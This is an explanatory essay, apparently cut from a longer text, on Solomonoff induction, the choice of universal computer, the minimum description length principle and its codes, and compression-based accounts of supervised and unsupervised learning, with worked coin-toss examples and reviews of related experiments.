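For example, a sequence may have an opening whose probability under the mixture is one in a million. If the predictor is changed to assign a probability of one half to each of the next 10,000 bits after that opening, this adds at most one bit of loss per prediction. Because the opening is so rare, the expected added loss is at most 0.01 bits. The changed predictor does no better than chance on those 10,000 bits of the sequence, but its added loss is only of the order of η when averaged over sources drawn with the mixture's own weights.

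Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can score well on average and still fail on rare kinds of task. Their theorem shows that such predictors exist, but it doesn't show that training tends to produce them. It also shows that a small gap in average log loss guarantees very little about performance on any one unusual source.

### The choice of computer

On the toy computer, the all-zeros program is 2 bits long and the program that repeats 0001 is 6 bits long. Another computer could swap these lengths. After 000, the first computer's mixture gives a probability of 0.083 that the next bit is 1, while the second's gives 0.917. After eight bits of the sequence, both put at least 97% of the weight on the correct program. The invariance theorem limits the total extra prediction error from a poor choice of computer, but that error falls on the early predictions, which are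 often the ones that matter.

It can be as bad as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that some universal computers have no programs shorter than m bits, for any m we choose. A predictor that uses such a computer could get all of its first m guesses wrong without violating the error bound. (For AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions with the same mixture, they show that a bad choice can do permanent harm.)

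One response is to average over computers instead of choosing one. Duersch and Catanach (2021), in *Parsimonious Inference*, derive a unique set of weights for a given collection of interpreters from how hard each is to simulate on the others. They acknowledge that the choice of collection is still subjective. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages over all universal computers and proves that the result is always the ordinary mixture for some universal computer, so averaging is still equivalent to choosing one.

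Solomonoff's predictor handles one sequence, whereas a machine learning system trains on many separate examples. Young's construction shows how those examples can correct for the choice of computer. Updating its weights on the examples is equivalent to switching to a computer on which they have shorter programs. The total excess loss never exceeds a fixed limit, so the average excess per example shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows.

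### Does it justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg argues that the proof that Solomonoff induction predicts well doesn't depend on its preference for short programs, so it doesn't justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. The proof assumes that the true source has some positive weight w and limits the excess loss to −log₂ w, whether or not w came from the length of a program. The toy mixture would have learned the repeated 0001 from any positive starting weight. Sterkenburg also cites a theorem that feeding the computer tosses of a biased coin gives exactly the same family of mixtures, even though two programs of equal length can then have different weights.

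Part of the preference for shorter programs survives this objection. There are infinitely many programs and their weights cannot add up to more than 1, so only finitely many can have a weight above any given positive level. Very long programs must therefore get very small weights under any scheme. But we can still rank a particular 1,000-bit program above every 10-bit one, contrary to Occam's razor.

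Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth raised in 2023. Defenders answer the objection about incomputability by saying that we can use a computable approximation. They answer the objection about the choice of computer by saying that all choices lead to the same predictions in the long run. But the predictions of two computable approximations need not converge, even on data from a computable source, so defenders cannot give both answers.

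The most developed reply comes from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They begin with an example in which the data alone don't favor any prediction. A function f takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and we have seen that it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Of the 19^16 functions that fit, exactly one nineteenth give each possible value for f(0). We would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0, but the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits equally well and gives 9. Experience with earlier functions doesn't help, because extrapolating from earlier problems to the next one is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Any learner that does better than chance must therefore start with a preference that doesn't come from the data.

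Ebtekar and colleagues propose that a learner should prefer what is *accessible* to it over what is simple in some absolute sense. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with an internet connection can obtain it with a one-line command, and someone who knows it by heart needs only the title. The authors therefore give the universal computer access to a store q of everything the learner already has, and measure program length with that store available. They prove that another predictor can beat the resulting mixture on given data by at most the number of bits of information about the data that its code contains and q does not, plus a constant. A predictor containing next year's share prices would predict them far better than the mixture, but nobody can write it today. A better programming language doesn't give another predictor a large advantage either, because if the learner has access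 to the language, its interpreter is already in q.

I think this is a good answer to the complaint about the choice of computer, although it accepts that the predictor depends on that choice. Learners with different background knowledge should make different early predictions. Similarly, when we measured file compression, we could leave out Chinchilla's parameters if both sides already had them. The theorem guarantees only that no accessible alternative is much better, not that the predictions will be accurate. It also doesn't solve Putnam's problem. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any computable predictor can do worse, by an unlimited margin, than another that takes about as much computing time, and they offer the mixture as a standard of comparison, not as a method.

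### Networks trained on random programs

Training a network to minimize log loss can turn it into a mixture predictor, even if nobody programmed it to be one. Suppose we generate many sequences with the toy computer, choosing a program for each in proportion to its weight. Of the sequences that begin with 000, 8.3% have a 1 as the next bit, so a network with the lowest possible average loss must give 1 a probability of 0.083 after 000, as the mixture does. The network's parameters stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has read.

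In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of network on the outputs of random programs run on universal computers. According to Young's summary, transformers, the design behind most language models, predicted this data better than the other networks but got worse on sequences of unfamiliar lengths. Work from 2026 traced the length problem to how the networks encoded positions. Cowsik and colleagues (2026) train the program generator together with the predictor.

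These experiments show that networks can learn some of the mixture's behaviour when trained on data made for the purpose. It is harder to show that ordinary language models do the same. Wan and Mei argue that they do, and Young describes one of their tests, in which extra training helped a model more on examples it had predicted badly than on those it had predicted well. But almost any learner has more to gain from examples it gets wrong. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects more generally that predictive success is "compatible with, but not diagnostic of, Solomonoff-like induction", because every good predictor exploits visible regularities.

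Sterkenburg notes that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal computer and time limit. The claim that language models approximate the ideal therefore has content only if it specifies a computer, or at least a measure of simplicity, and predicts which regularities a model will learn first. Ebtekar and colleagues, though sympathetic to the claim, point out that training data from random programs do not determine how a network behaves on new inputs. Where networks generalize well, this must be partly due to biases they had before training.

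### Asking models for the short program

In *The Kolmogorov Test*, Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested the ideal more directly by showing language models a sequence of bytes and asking for the shortest Python program that prints it. Some sequences were 128-byte pieces of natural data, and others were synthetic, generated by random programs in a small language built for the test. They also trained their own model, SeqCoder, on a million pairs of synthetic sequences and programs. The table gives the percentage of programs that printed the right sequence. The figures in brackets are the length of the correct programs divided by the length of gzip's compressed version of the same data, so anything above 1 is worse than gzip.

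| Data | Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | GPT-4o | SeqCoder, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 16-bit | 35.6 (1.66) | 69.5 (1.34) | under 0.1 |
| Speech, 8-bit | 15.0 (1.66) | 36.4 (1.43) | 0.1 |
| Speech, summary features | 29.6 (1.58) | 83.8 (1.33) | 0.1 |
| DNA | 24.8 (2.06) | 50.3 (1.73) | 0 |
| Wikipedia text | 6.5 (3.17) | 54.2 (1.94) | 0 |
| Synthetic | 33.3 (2.18) | 44.7 (1.65) | 92.5 (0.56) |

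The researchers read a sample of the correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama. More than 95% of those for natural data simply wrote out the input in some form, compared with 20% of those for synthetic data. SeqCoder found real patterns in the synthetic sequences, but almost none of that ability carried over to speech, DNA or text.

The test is harsh in some respects. A 128-byte piece of speech may have no program much shorter than itself, and the researchers measured the length of the Python programs with gzip, which isn't designed for such short programs. SeqCoder's programs had a more suitable encoding, which accounts for part of its advantage. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 could do.

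Still, the results show that a model can compress text well through its predictions without being able to write a short program that reproduces the text. The compression view tends to treat these two abilities as one. With an arithmetic coder attached, Llama 2 compressed Wikipedia text far better than gzip, not counting the size of its parameters. When the much larger Llama 3.1 was asked to write a program that outputs a short piece of the same text, it usually failed, and the programs that worked were three times as long as gzip's output.

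## The minimum description length principle

No computer can search through all programs for the shortest one that reproduces the data. In a 1978 paper, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen avoided that search by narrowing what counts as a description. A statistician chooses a class of models, such as coins with any probability of heads or polynomials of any degree, then looks for the shortest description that uses a member of that class. If the class is simple enough, a computer can find that description. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) credits Rissanen's paper with both the method and its name, *minimum description length* (MDL).

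Because of this restriction, MDL can miss regularities in the data. A short program can print the digits of π, but those digits look like noise to someone who models data only as coin flips. Grünwald accepts this limitation because no automatic method can find every regularity.

Rissanen's rule addresses a common problem in statistics. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through any n points, but if the measurements contain errors, it reproduces the errors too and usually predicts new points badly. This is called *overfitting*. A straight line avoids it but may miss a real curve. MDL settles the matter by counting the bits needed to describe the curve itself. It selects the hypothesis H that minimizes

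L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe H and L(D | H) is the number needed to describe the data D once H is known. A complicated curve makes the first term large, and a badly fitting one makes the second term large.

If H assigns probabilities to data, the Kraft inequality gives −log₂ P(D | H) for the second term. The first term still depends on how we write down the hypothesis, and there are many ways to do that. Three kinds of code handle this problem differently.

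### The two-part code

Suppose a coin lands heads 70 times in 100 tosses, and we want to know whether to treat it as fair or as biased by an unknown amount. If we treat it as fair, each toss takes 1 bit to encode, or 100 bits in total. A code that assumes a 0.7 probability of heads uses 0.515 bits for each head and 1.737 for each tail, or 88.1 bits in total. But the receiver doesn't know 0.7 in advance, so the sender has to transmit it first.

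*Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) describes the simplest way to do so. The number of heads can be anything from 0 to 100, so its codeword takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits. The full description then takes 94.8 bits, already fewer than the fair coin requires.

That code is more precise than it needs to be. If the sender used 0.65 instead of 0.7, the data would take only 0.8 bits more, because 100 tosses can't pin down a coin's bias to the nearest hundredth. Ten values spaced 0.1 apart take only log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, which brings the total down to 91.5. With more tosses a finer grid is worthwhile, and the best spacing shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Each parameter therefore takes about ½ log₂ n bits. For a model with k parameters, Rissanen's 1978 formula for the total is

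−log₂ P(D | best parameters) + (k/2) · log₂ n,

leaving out terms that don't grow with n.

If the coin had landed heads 55 times, the best-fitting bias would describe the tosses in 99.3 bits. That saves 0.7 bits over the fair coin, but the bias itself takes 3.3 bits, so the total is 102.6 and the rule selects the fair coin. (If the grid contains 0.5 and 0.6 but not 0.55, the total is 103.3.)

### The normalized maximum likelihood code

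Two-part codes waste some of their codewords because they give each sequence more than one. A sequence with 70 heads, for example, has one codeword that starts with a bias of 0.7, another that starts with 0.6, another with 0.8, and so on, but the sender only uses the shortest. A code that gives each sequence a single codeword can make the codewords shorter.

Ideally, such a code would give every sequence the probability that its own best-fitting bias gives it. With two tosses, the best bias is 1 for HH and 0 for TT, which gives each of them a probability of 1. For HT and TH the best bias is ½, which gives each a probability of ¼. The four probabilities add up to 2.5, so by the Kraft inequality no code can have the matching lengths. Dividing each by 2.5 gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1. The code with lengths matching these new probabilities is called the *normalized maximum likelihood*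 (NML) code.

Every sequence now takes log₂ 2.5 = 1.32 bits more than it would if the receiver had known its best bias in advance. Statisticians call this excess the *regret*. Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. Any other set of probabilities must give at least one sequence a lower probability than NML does, and the regret on that sequence is larger.

The logarithm of the sum, here log₂ 2.5, is the model's *parametric complexity*. It grows with the number of different data sets that the model can fit well. For 100 tosses it is 3.72 bits, so the NML code takes 91.9 bits for 70 heads and 103.0 bits for 55. Boullé and colleagues give the approximation ½ log₂(πn/2), which is 3.65 bits for n = 100.

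Parametric complexity can differ between models with the same number of parameters. Grünwald illustrates this with two laws from psychology that relate the physical intensity of a stimulus, such as a light, to how strong it seems. Fechner's law is y = a·ln(x + b) and Stevens's is y = a·x^b, each with random error added. When researchers generated many samples of four points from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to each sample, Stevens's law still fitted better in 67% of them. Its formula can produce more curve shapes, so it can fit the random errors more closely. The (k/2) · log₂ n penalty doesn't correct for this because it is the same for both laws, whereas NML gives Stevens's law a larger penalty.

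Gideon Schwarz derived the shorter formula from Bayesian statistics in 1978, the same year as Rissanen, and statisticians know it as the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. Grünwald rejects the claim, sometimes made, that MDL is just BIC, because the terms that BIC leaves out can decide the outcome in small samples and because the formula fails when the number of parameters is close to the number of observations.

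### The prequential code

In the third approach, the sender transmits no parameters and encodes each toss with a bias estimated from the earlier tosses. The receiver has already decoded those tosses, so it makes the same estimate. The code length is the total log loss of a predictor that learns from each toss after predicting it.

The obvious estimate, the fraction of heads so far, doesn't work. After two heads it gives tails a probability of zero, and if the next toss is tails, the code length is infinite. The eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a safer rule, which pretends that one extra head and one extra tail have already occurred:

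probability of heads = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2).

For the sequence HHT, the rule gives the three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. Their product is 1/12, which corresponds to a code length of 3.6 bits. The sequence THH gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 1/12. The order never matters under this rule, so the length depends only on the number of heads. For 100 tosses, the length is 91.3 bits with 70 heads and 102.3 bits with 55 heads.

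Boullé and colleagues show that a different procedure gives the same lengths. The sender first states the number of heads, which takes log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, and then gives the position of the actual sequence in a list of all sequences with that many heads. With 70 heads, the list has about 2.9 × 10²⁵ entries, so the position takes 84.6 bits and the total is 91.3 bits.

The table compares the codes. The last column shows the number of heads in 100 tosses at which each code becomes shorter than the fair coin's 100 bits.

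| Code | 70 heads | 55 heads | Heads needed to beat the fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 100 | 100 | |
| Two-part, 6.7 bits for the bias | 94.8 | 105.9 | 66 |
| Two-part, 3.3 bits for the bias | 91.5 | 102.6 | 61 |
| Normalized maximum likelihood | 91.9 | 103.0 | 62 |
| Prequential, Laplace's rule | 91.3 | 102.3 | 61 |

A fair coin gives a result at least as lopsided as 61 to 39 about 3.5% of the time, so in this example MDL is about as strict as an ordinary significance test.

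No code in the table is best for all data. Laplace's rule gives a slightly shorter code than NML when heads and tails are fairly balanced, but if all 100 tosses are heads, Laplace's rule takes 6.7 bits and NML takes 3.7. Boullé and colleagues suggest using the code with Laplace's lengths in practice, because most sequences of tosses from a fair coin are close to balanced. NML has the better worst-case guarantee.

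The prequential code also extends easily to neural networks and other models too large for their parametric complexity to be calculated. It resembles cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests it on the rest, but the prequential code tests the model on each item exactly once and uses only earlier items to predict later ones.

### Bayesian inference and minimum message length

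A Bayesian statistician starts with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis before the data arrive. Bayes's rule then makes the probability of a hypothesis H, given the data, proportional to P(D | H) · P(H). The most probable hypothesis is therefore the one that minimizes

−log₂ P(D | H) − log₂ P(H).

This is the two-part code again, with −log₂ P(H) as the length of the hypothesis. Every code for hypotheses corresponds to a prior, and vice versa.

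Bayesians can also average over the hypotheses instead of choosing one. If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average probability of a particular sequence with 70 heads corresponds to a code length of 91.3 bits, the same as under Laplace's rule. For a given prior over a list of hypotheses, averaging never gives a longer code than the two-part version, because the average is a sum over all the hypotheses and the two-part code uses only the largest term.

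Grünwald nevertheless denies that MDL is a special case of Bayesian inference. One of his reasons is that MDL permits codes that no prior produces. NML is an example, because its probabilities depend on how many tosses there will be. If there are two tosses in all, it gives two heads a probability of 0.400. If there are three, the probability that the first two are heads is 0.397. No prior over coins could make the first two tosses depend on whether a third will follow. (This also means that NML can't encode a stream of unknown length.)

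Priors also mean different things in Bayesian inference and MDL. Many spam filters treat the words of a message as independent, which is known to be false. A strict Bayesian who used such a model would have to be certain that one of its members was true. MDL doesn't require this belief, because it uses the prior only as a device for getting short codes. It also has a rule for choosing the prior, which is to keep the worst-case regret small. For coins, the best-known prior of this kind is due to Harold Jeffreys and amounts to adding half a head and half a tail in Laplace's rule instead of one of each. It gives 91.8 bits for 70 heads, close to NML's 91.9.

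The *minimum message length* principle, or MML, is closer than MDL to ordinary Bayesian practice. Chris Wallace and David Boulton published it in 1968, ten years before Rissanen's paper, and Wallace developed it without knowing about Kolmogorov complexity. MML always uses a two-part code and minimizes the average length of the whole message, calculated with a prior that expresses the statistician's beliefs. MDL instead limits the worst-case excess length over the best member of the model. In practice the two often give similar results. MML is useful when people need a single interpretable answer, such as one evolutionary tree for a group of species. A weighted average of several incompatible trees might predict better, but a biologist would learn very little from it.

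Selecting the best hypothesis can differ from predicting well. Vitányi and Li (2000), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, imagine a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, where the evidence so far makes the first value twice as probable as the second. The best single hypothesis is 1/3, but the best estimate of the probability of heads on the next toss is the weighted average, 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Solomonoff induction predicts with a weighted average of this kind. Anyone who keeps only the hypothesis with the shortest description loses some accuracy, although Vitányi and Li prove that the loss is almost always small in the idealized setting they study.

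### When the ideal version works

That setting removes Rissanen's restriction. *Ideal MDL* measures both parts of the description with Kolmogorov complexity and selects the hypothesis that minimizes

K(H) + K(D | H),

where K(D | H) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data when given H. No computer can calculate this in general, but it seems to remove the choice of code for hypotheses. Vitányi and Li ask when it agrees with Bayes's rule, in which the two terms are −log₂ P(H) and −log₂ P(D | H). Their answer has two conditions.

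One condition is that the data must be random relative to the hypothesis, meaning that they look like a typical result of it. If 100 tosses all land heads, −log₂ P(D | H) is 100 bits under the fair-coin hypothesis, as it is for any other sequence of that length, so Bayes's rule counts heavily against the fair coin. But a very short program can print 100 heads, so K(D | H) is small and the ideal sum hardly counts against the fair coin. Replacing −log₂ P(D | H) with K(D | H) would therefore hide how badly the hypothesis explains the data.

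The other condition is that the hypothesis must be typical of the prior. For example, a prior that spreads its weight evenly over a million possible biases gives each a code length of about 20 bits. A bias of exactly ½ fails the condition because a short program can specify it, which makes K(H) much smaller than −log₂ P(H). Under the prior that Solomonoff induction uses, the condition always holds because that prior gives more weight to hypotheses with short programs. When both conditions hold, ideal MDL, practical MDL, MML and Bayesian inference select nearly the same hypothesis.

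### The choice of code

The most common objection to MDL is that which hypotheses have short descriptions depends on the code. With 63 heads in 100 tosses, the coarser two-part code in the table selects a biased coin and the finer one selects a fair coin, even though neither code contains a mistake. If people could choose the code after seeing the data, they could assign the observed sequence the codeword "1" and claim perfect compression.

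MDL therefore requires them to fix the code beforehand. For many classes of model, this is enough to make a two-part code select the true source eventually, if the class contains it, whichever code they chose. But the amount of data needed depends on the code, and the result offers no help with a sample of 100. (The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity has the same weakness.)

Grünwald replies that NML removes the choice, at least for a short list of well-behaved models. NML's code lengths don't change if someone describes the models differently, for instance by the odds of heads instead of the probability. This is a good answer for those models, but it doesn't apply to some very common ones. For measurements that follow a bell curve with an unknown center, the sum that defines the parametric complexity is infinite, because the center could be anywhere. Statisticians then have to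 favor some values over others, for instance by first sending a limit on how far the center can be from zero.

The modern version of the theory openly favors some parameter values over others. Grünwald and Roos weight the values with a *luckiness function*, which gives shorter codes to data that fit the favored values and longer codes to the rest. The name fits because the statistician gains only if the data turn out that way. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) points out that choosing a prior is subjective and is equivalent to choosing a luckiness function. In such cases MDL is not meaningfully more objective than Bayesian inference.

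The list of models to compare is also a choice, and it can change the conclusion. Suppose 100 tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails. A fair-coin model takes 100 bits to encode them and a biased-coin model using Laplace's rule takes 103.0, so someone who compared only these two would conclude that the sequence was noise. A model with two parameters, one for the probability of heads after a head and one for the probability of heads after a tail, takes only 12.3 bits. A model with a single parameter, the probability that a toss repeats the previous one, takes 7.6.

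Grünwald acknowledges that MDL does not determine whether the biased coin or the repetition model is the natural one-parameter case. He adds that every method that selects both a model and its parameters requires the same choice. Treating all hypotheses alike would avoid this choice but cause extreme overfitting.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, raises a more practical doubt in his online notebook, *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)*. Many other methods also add a penalty for complexity to a measure of fit. He isn't convinced that MDL does much better than these methods, or that it always beats using no penalty. He also worries about the code for models, though he recognizes that one-part codes such as NML were designed to meet that concern. Grünwald cites excellent results in fitting curves and in selecting networks of related variables, along with poor results elsewhere. He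 blames some of the failures on people applying large-sample formulas to small samples, and notes that one poor result from 1997 disappeared with a more reasonable code. These explanations defend the principle, but they also confirm that the choice of code matters in practice.

### Short descriptions and true ones

Grünwald argues that using MDL does not mean claiming that the world is simple or that simple models are more likely to be true. He describes MDL as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be clever or stupid but not true or false. He is answering another criticism, that a preference for simple models must mislead us because the world is complicated.

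Suppose the coin's real probability of heads is 0.55. If it lands heads 55 times in 100 tosses, every code in the table wrongly selects the fair coin. But an estimate from 100 tosses is typically off by about 0.05, so predictions based on 0.5 are about as good as those based on a typical estimate. If the coin lands heads 550 times in 1,000 tosses, the best-fitting bias takes 992.8 bits for the data and 5.0 for the parameter. The total of 997.8 is below the 1,000 bits that the fair coin takes, so the rule now selects a biased coin.

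Similarly, if the true curve is exponential and the only models are polynomials, none of them is correct. As the data accumulate, MDL selects polynomials of increasing degree, which come closer and closer to the curve.

Rissanen went further and held that statisticians should stop assuming a true source. On his view, a model is a language for describing regularities in the data, and noise is whatever that language can't compress. What counts as noise therefore depends on the models tried so far, and a better one may always turn up, as it did for the alternating tosses.

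Rissanen designed MDL to work without assuming that any model on the list is true, and it often works well when all of them are false. But Grünwald and John Langford found classification problems where the true source isn't among the models and MDL keeps selecting an overly complex model that predicts poorly, however much data it receives. Bayesian inference can fail in the same way. Grünwald calls it "a bit ironic" that MDL, despite its design, is most reliable when one of the models is true.

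## Compression as one account of supervised and unsupervised learning

The coin and curve examples of MDL each involve one set of data. Unsupervised learning also has one, the inputs, while supervised learning has both inputs and labels. The compression view measures both by code length, and the only difference is that in supervised learning the receiver already has the inputs.

In supervised learning the sender and receiver both hold the inputs, as in Burfoot's example of the labeled pictures, and the sender transmits only the labels. The blog post *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* writes the ideal length of this message as K(W | U), the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels W when given the inputs U. A practical program of this kind contains a classifier and a list of corrections. If an arithmetic coder writes the corrections, they take about as many bits as the classifier's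 total log loss. In unsupervised learning the receiver starts with nothing and the sender transmits the inputs themselves. For a model that gives probabilities to both, the two code lengths add up:

−log₂ P(x, y) = −log₂ P(x) − log₂ P(y | x).

The first term on the right is the loss of an unsupervised model, and the second is the loss of a classifier. The equation doesn't show why minimizing the first term should reduce the second.

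### Bits saved on labels

Suppose we want to tell cats from dogs by weight alone. We allow 512 cut-off weights, with dogs either above or below the cut-off, which makes 1,024 rules. We have 50 labeled animals and 10,000 unlabeled ones. Cat and dog weights follow bell curves of equal width, with centers six standard deviations apart.

A model of the weights with two narrow bell curves needs about two thirds of a bit less per animal than a model with one wide curve. Over 10,000 animals that saves more than 6,000 bits, far more than it takes to describe the extra parameters, so a good compressor will find the gap between the groups without labels. Only one cut-off lies in the middle of the gap, which leaves two rules to choose from. The table covers the case where one rule on each list gets all 50 labels right. It uses Burfoot's bound on the chance that a rule with an error rate above 10% does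 so by luck.

| How the sender transmits the 50 labels | Bits | Bound on a lucky fit |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 50 | |
| As one of 1,024 rules | 11 | above 1, so no guarantee |
| As one of the 2 rules left after modelling the weights | 2 | 1.0% |

Using the unlabeled animals saves nine bits, which is enough to make an empty guarantee useful. If the labels instead recorded whether each animal has an even-numbered birthday, the compressor would find the same gap, but the gap would not save any bits.

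### Sutskever's argument

In a 2023 talk in Berkeley, Ilya Sutskever used savings of this kind to argue that unsupervised learning can have a mathematical foundation, as supervised learning does (reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*).

He began with the guarantee for supervised learning, a relative of Burfoot's bound that also covers rules with some training errors. If a learner chooses from a finite set of |F| functions and trains on N random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the set satisfies

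test error ≤ training error + √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / N).

With 1,024 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the test error exceeds the training error by at most 3.4 percentage points. If the training error is low, the test error will therefore be low too, as long as the test examples come from the same source.

Unsupervised learning has no such guarantee, because engineers train the model on one objective, such as predicting the next word, and judge it on another, such as classifying reviews. Uniformly random data contain nothing to learn. Sutskever gave one case in which unsupervised learning clearly has to work, although most cases are less clear-cut. A substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. It has 26! possible keys, so specifying one takes 88 bits. If a model of English saves two bits per letter compared with random letters, 44 letters of ciphertext are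 enough to identify the right key, without any paired examples of ciphertext and plaintext.

His general argument concerns two data sets, unlabeled data X and the data Y for the task we care about. A good compressor C that receives both together can use patterns in one to shorten the other, so

C(X, Y) ≤ C(X) + C(Y),

and the difference between the two sides measures the structure they share. He then asked how much a learner could regret its use of X, compared with any other learner that had the same data. For the ideal compressor, which encodes Y in K(Y | X) bits, the answer is very little. For every computable compressor C,

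K(Y | X) < |C(Y | X)| + K(C) + O(1),

where |C(Y | X)| is the length of C's output and K(C) is the length of the shortest program for C itself. The proof is that of the invariance theorem, with C's program in place of the interpreter. If X contains anything useful about Y, the ideal compressor has used it, and if X is useless, nobody else could have gained from it either.

Networks can't take a whole data set as an input in this way, though they can train on one. Sutskever therefore moved from conditional to joint compression with the identity

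K(X, Y) = K(X) + K(Y | X) + O(log K(X, Y)).

The term K(X) doesn't depend on how we encode Y, so a program that describes both data sets as briefly as possible must also describe Y briefly given X. Joint compression is easy to attempt because the log losses on two data sets add up, so an engineer can combine the data and train one model to predict them. Finally, he argued that gradient descent on a large network is a search through small programs, so larger networks should come closer to the ideal compressor, though he cautioned that this analogy doesn't hold everywhere.

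The result for unsupervised learning is much weaker than the one for supervised learning. Regret can be low even when X is useless and the labels are unpredictable. An engineer can measure training error, but no program can compute K(Y | X), so nobody can check how much regret a real system has. The extra terms also matter for small tasks. Any realistic compressor's program is longer than 50 bits, so the inequality gives no information about the 50 animal labels. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that today's models "just generalize dramatically worse than people", which would be surprising if large networks were already close to a compressor without regret.

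### Evidence from reviews and images

Sutskever's thinking dated back to work at OpenAI around 2016. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with 4,096 internal units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They looked for units whose values could predict whether a film review was positive. A threshold on a single unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews. A classifier that used all 4,096 units reached 92.88%, and the best system of the time, which had also trained on unlabeled reviews, reached 94.09%.

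Naming one of 4,096 units takes 12 bits, and a threshold takes a few more. With an error rate of 7.7%, each label takes 0.39 bits instead of 1, so 1,000 labels take about 410 bits in total. This total excludes the network's parameters, which the receiver can reproduce by repeating the training on the unlabeled reviews. At the network's rate of 1.12 bits per byte, an average Amazon review takes roughly 520 bits, compared with one bit for the sentiment label. Training a network only to predict bytes would not lead it to store that bit unless it helped predict the words that follow. The bit evidently did help, since the researchers could make the network generate favorable or unfavorable reviews by fixing the unit's value.

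On short film reviews from another collection, Radford and colleagues' network matched earlier systems with as few as a dozen labels and beat all of them with a few hundred. The advantage shrank as the task moved away from product reviews. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, ten thousand times more labels improved accuracy by little more than one percentage point, to 95.22%, and a simple classifier based on short phrases did slightly better. On sentences describing pictures, the network did clearly worse than older methods.

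In *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained a transformer to predict the next pixel in unlabeled photographs. Sutskever valued this test because people can explain a language model's success without compression, by saying that it learned which words tend to follow others. OpenAI's *Image GPT* describes pixel prediction as "not obviously relevant to image classification". To test whether it helps, the researchers left the network unchanged and used labeled pictures to fit a simple classifier, called a *linear probe*, to its internal values. The probe reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The 99% that Sutskever quoted in his talk comes from another test in *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, in which the researchers used the labels to retrain the whole network.

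Both experiments support the claim that modelling inputs can reduce the number of bits needed to encode labels, but they don't test the comparison with an ideal compressor. The argument also leaves part of the result unexplained. K(Y | X) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes Y from X, however complicated that program is, whereas a linear probe can read only information that the network stores in a very simple form. According to the summary of his talk published as *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever acknowledged that compression doesn't explain why networks store information this way.

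### When unlabeled data have nothing to offer

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue more generally, in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, that unlabeled inputs can help only if the label causes the inputs, or if something else causes both. For example, the intention to write a 7 causes the handwritten image. Images of the same digit therefore resemble each other, and a learner can group them without labels. Similarly, an animal's species affects its weight.

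Now suppose that the inputs cause the label. For example, a cell cuts and rejoins genetic messages according to their sequence, and a learner has to predict where the cuts will fall. The cell's machinery works the same way whichever sequences it receives, so a list of sequences alone reveals nothing about the machinery. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) expresses this in terms of program length: knowing the distribution of the inputs doesn't shorten the description of the rule that turns inputs into labels, or vice versa.

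Schölkopf and colleagues checked the idea against published results. In one set of regression problems, unlabeled data reduced the error in all seven cases where the target was a cause of the inputs or shared a cause with them (p = 0.0156, the lowest value this test can give for seven cases). In nine cases where the inputs caused the target, unlabeled data usually helped little (p = 0.65). The samples are small, and the researchers classified the problems by their own judgment. Real problems also mix both directions, and Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) still write in *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* that the reason unlabeled data help is "not fully understood".

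This is consistent with Sutskever's inequality, which already allows for a useless X. But the inequality alone can't explain why unsupervised learning succeeds. The explanation also requires the empirical fact that the data people collect have a lot in common with the tasks they care about.

### Computing cost

The ideal compressor has unlimited running time. Suppose someone encrypts a gigabyte of zeros with a 256-bit key. The key, the encryption program and the number of zeros are enough to reproduce the file, so its Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few thousand bits plus the length of the encryption program, but to anyone without the key it looks like eight billion random bits.

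The step from joint to conditional compression has the same problem. Mazor and colleagues used one-way functions to show that data that are easy to compress can be hard to predict. Let the labels Y be random bits, and let the unlabeled data X be the same bits scrambled by a one-way function that gives every input a different output. X and Y together take hardly more bits than X alone, so by Sutskever's identity the labels should need almost no extra bits once we have X, yet no fast learner can recover Y from X.

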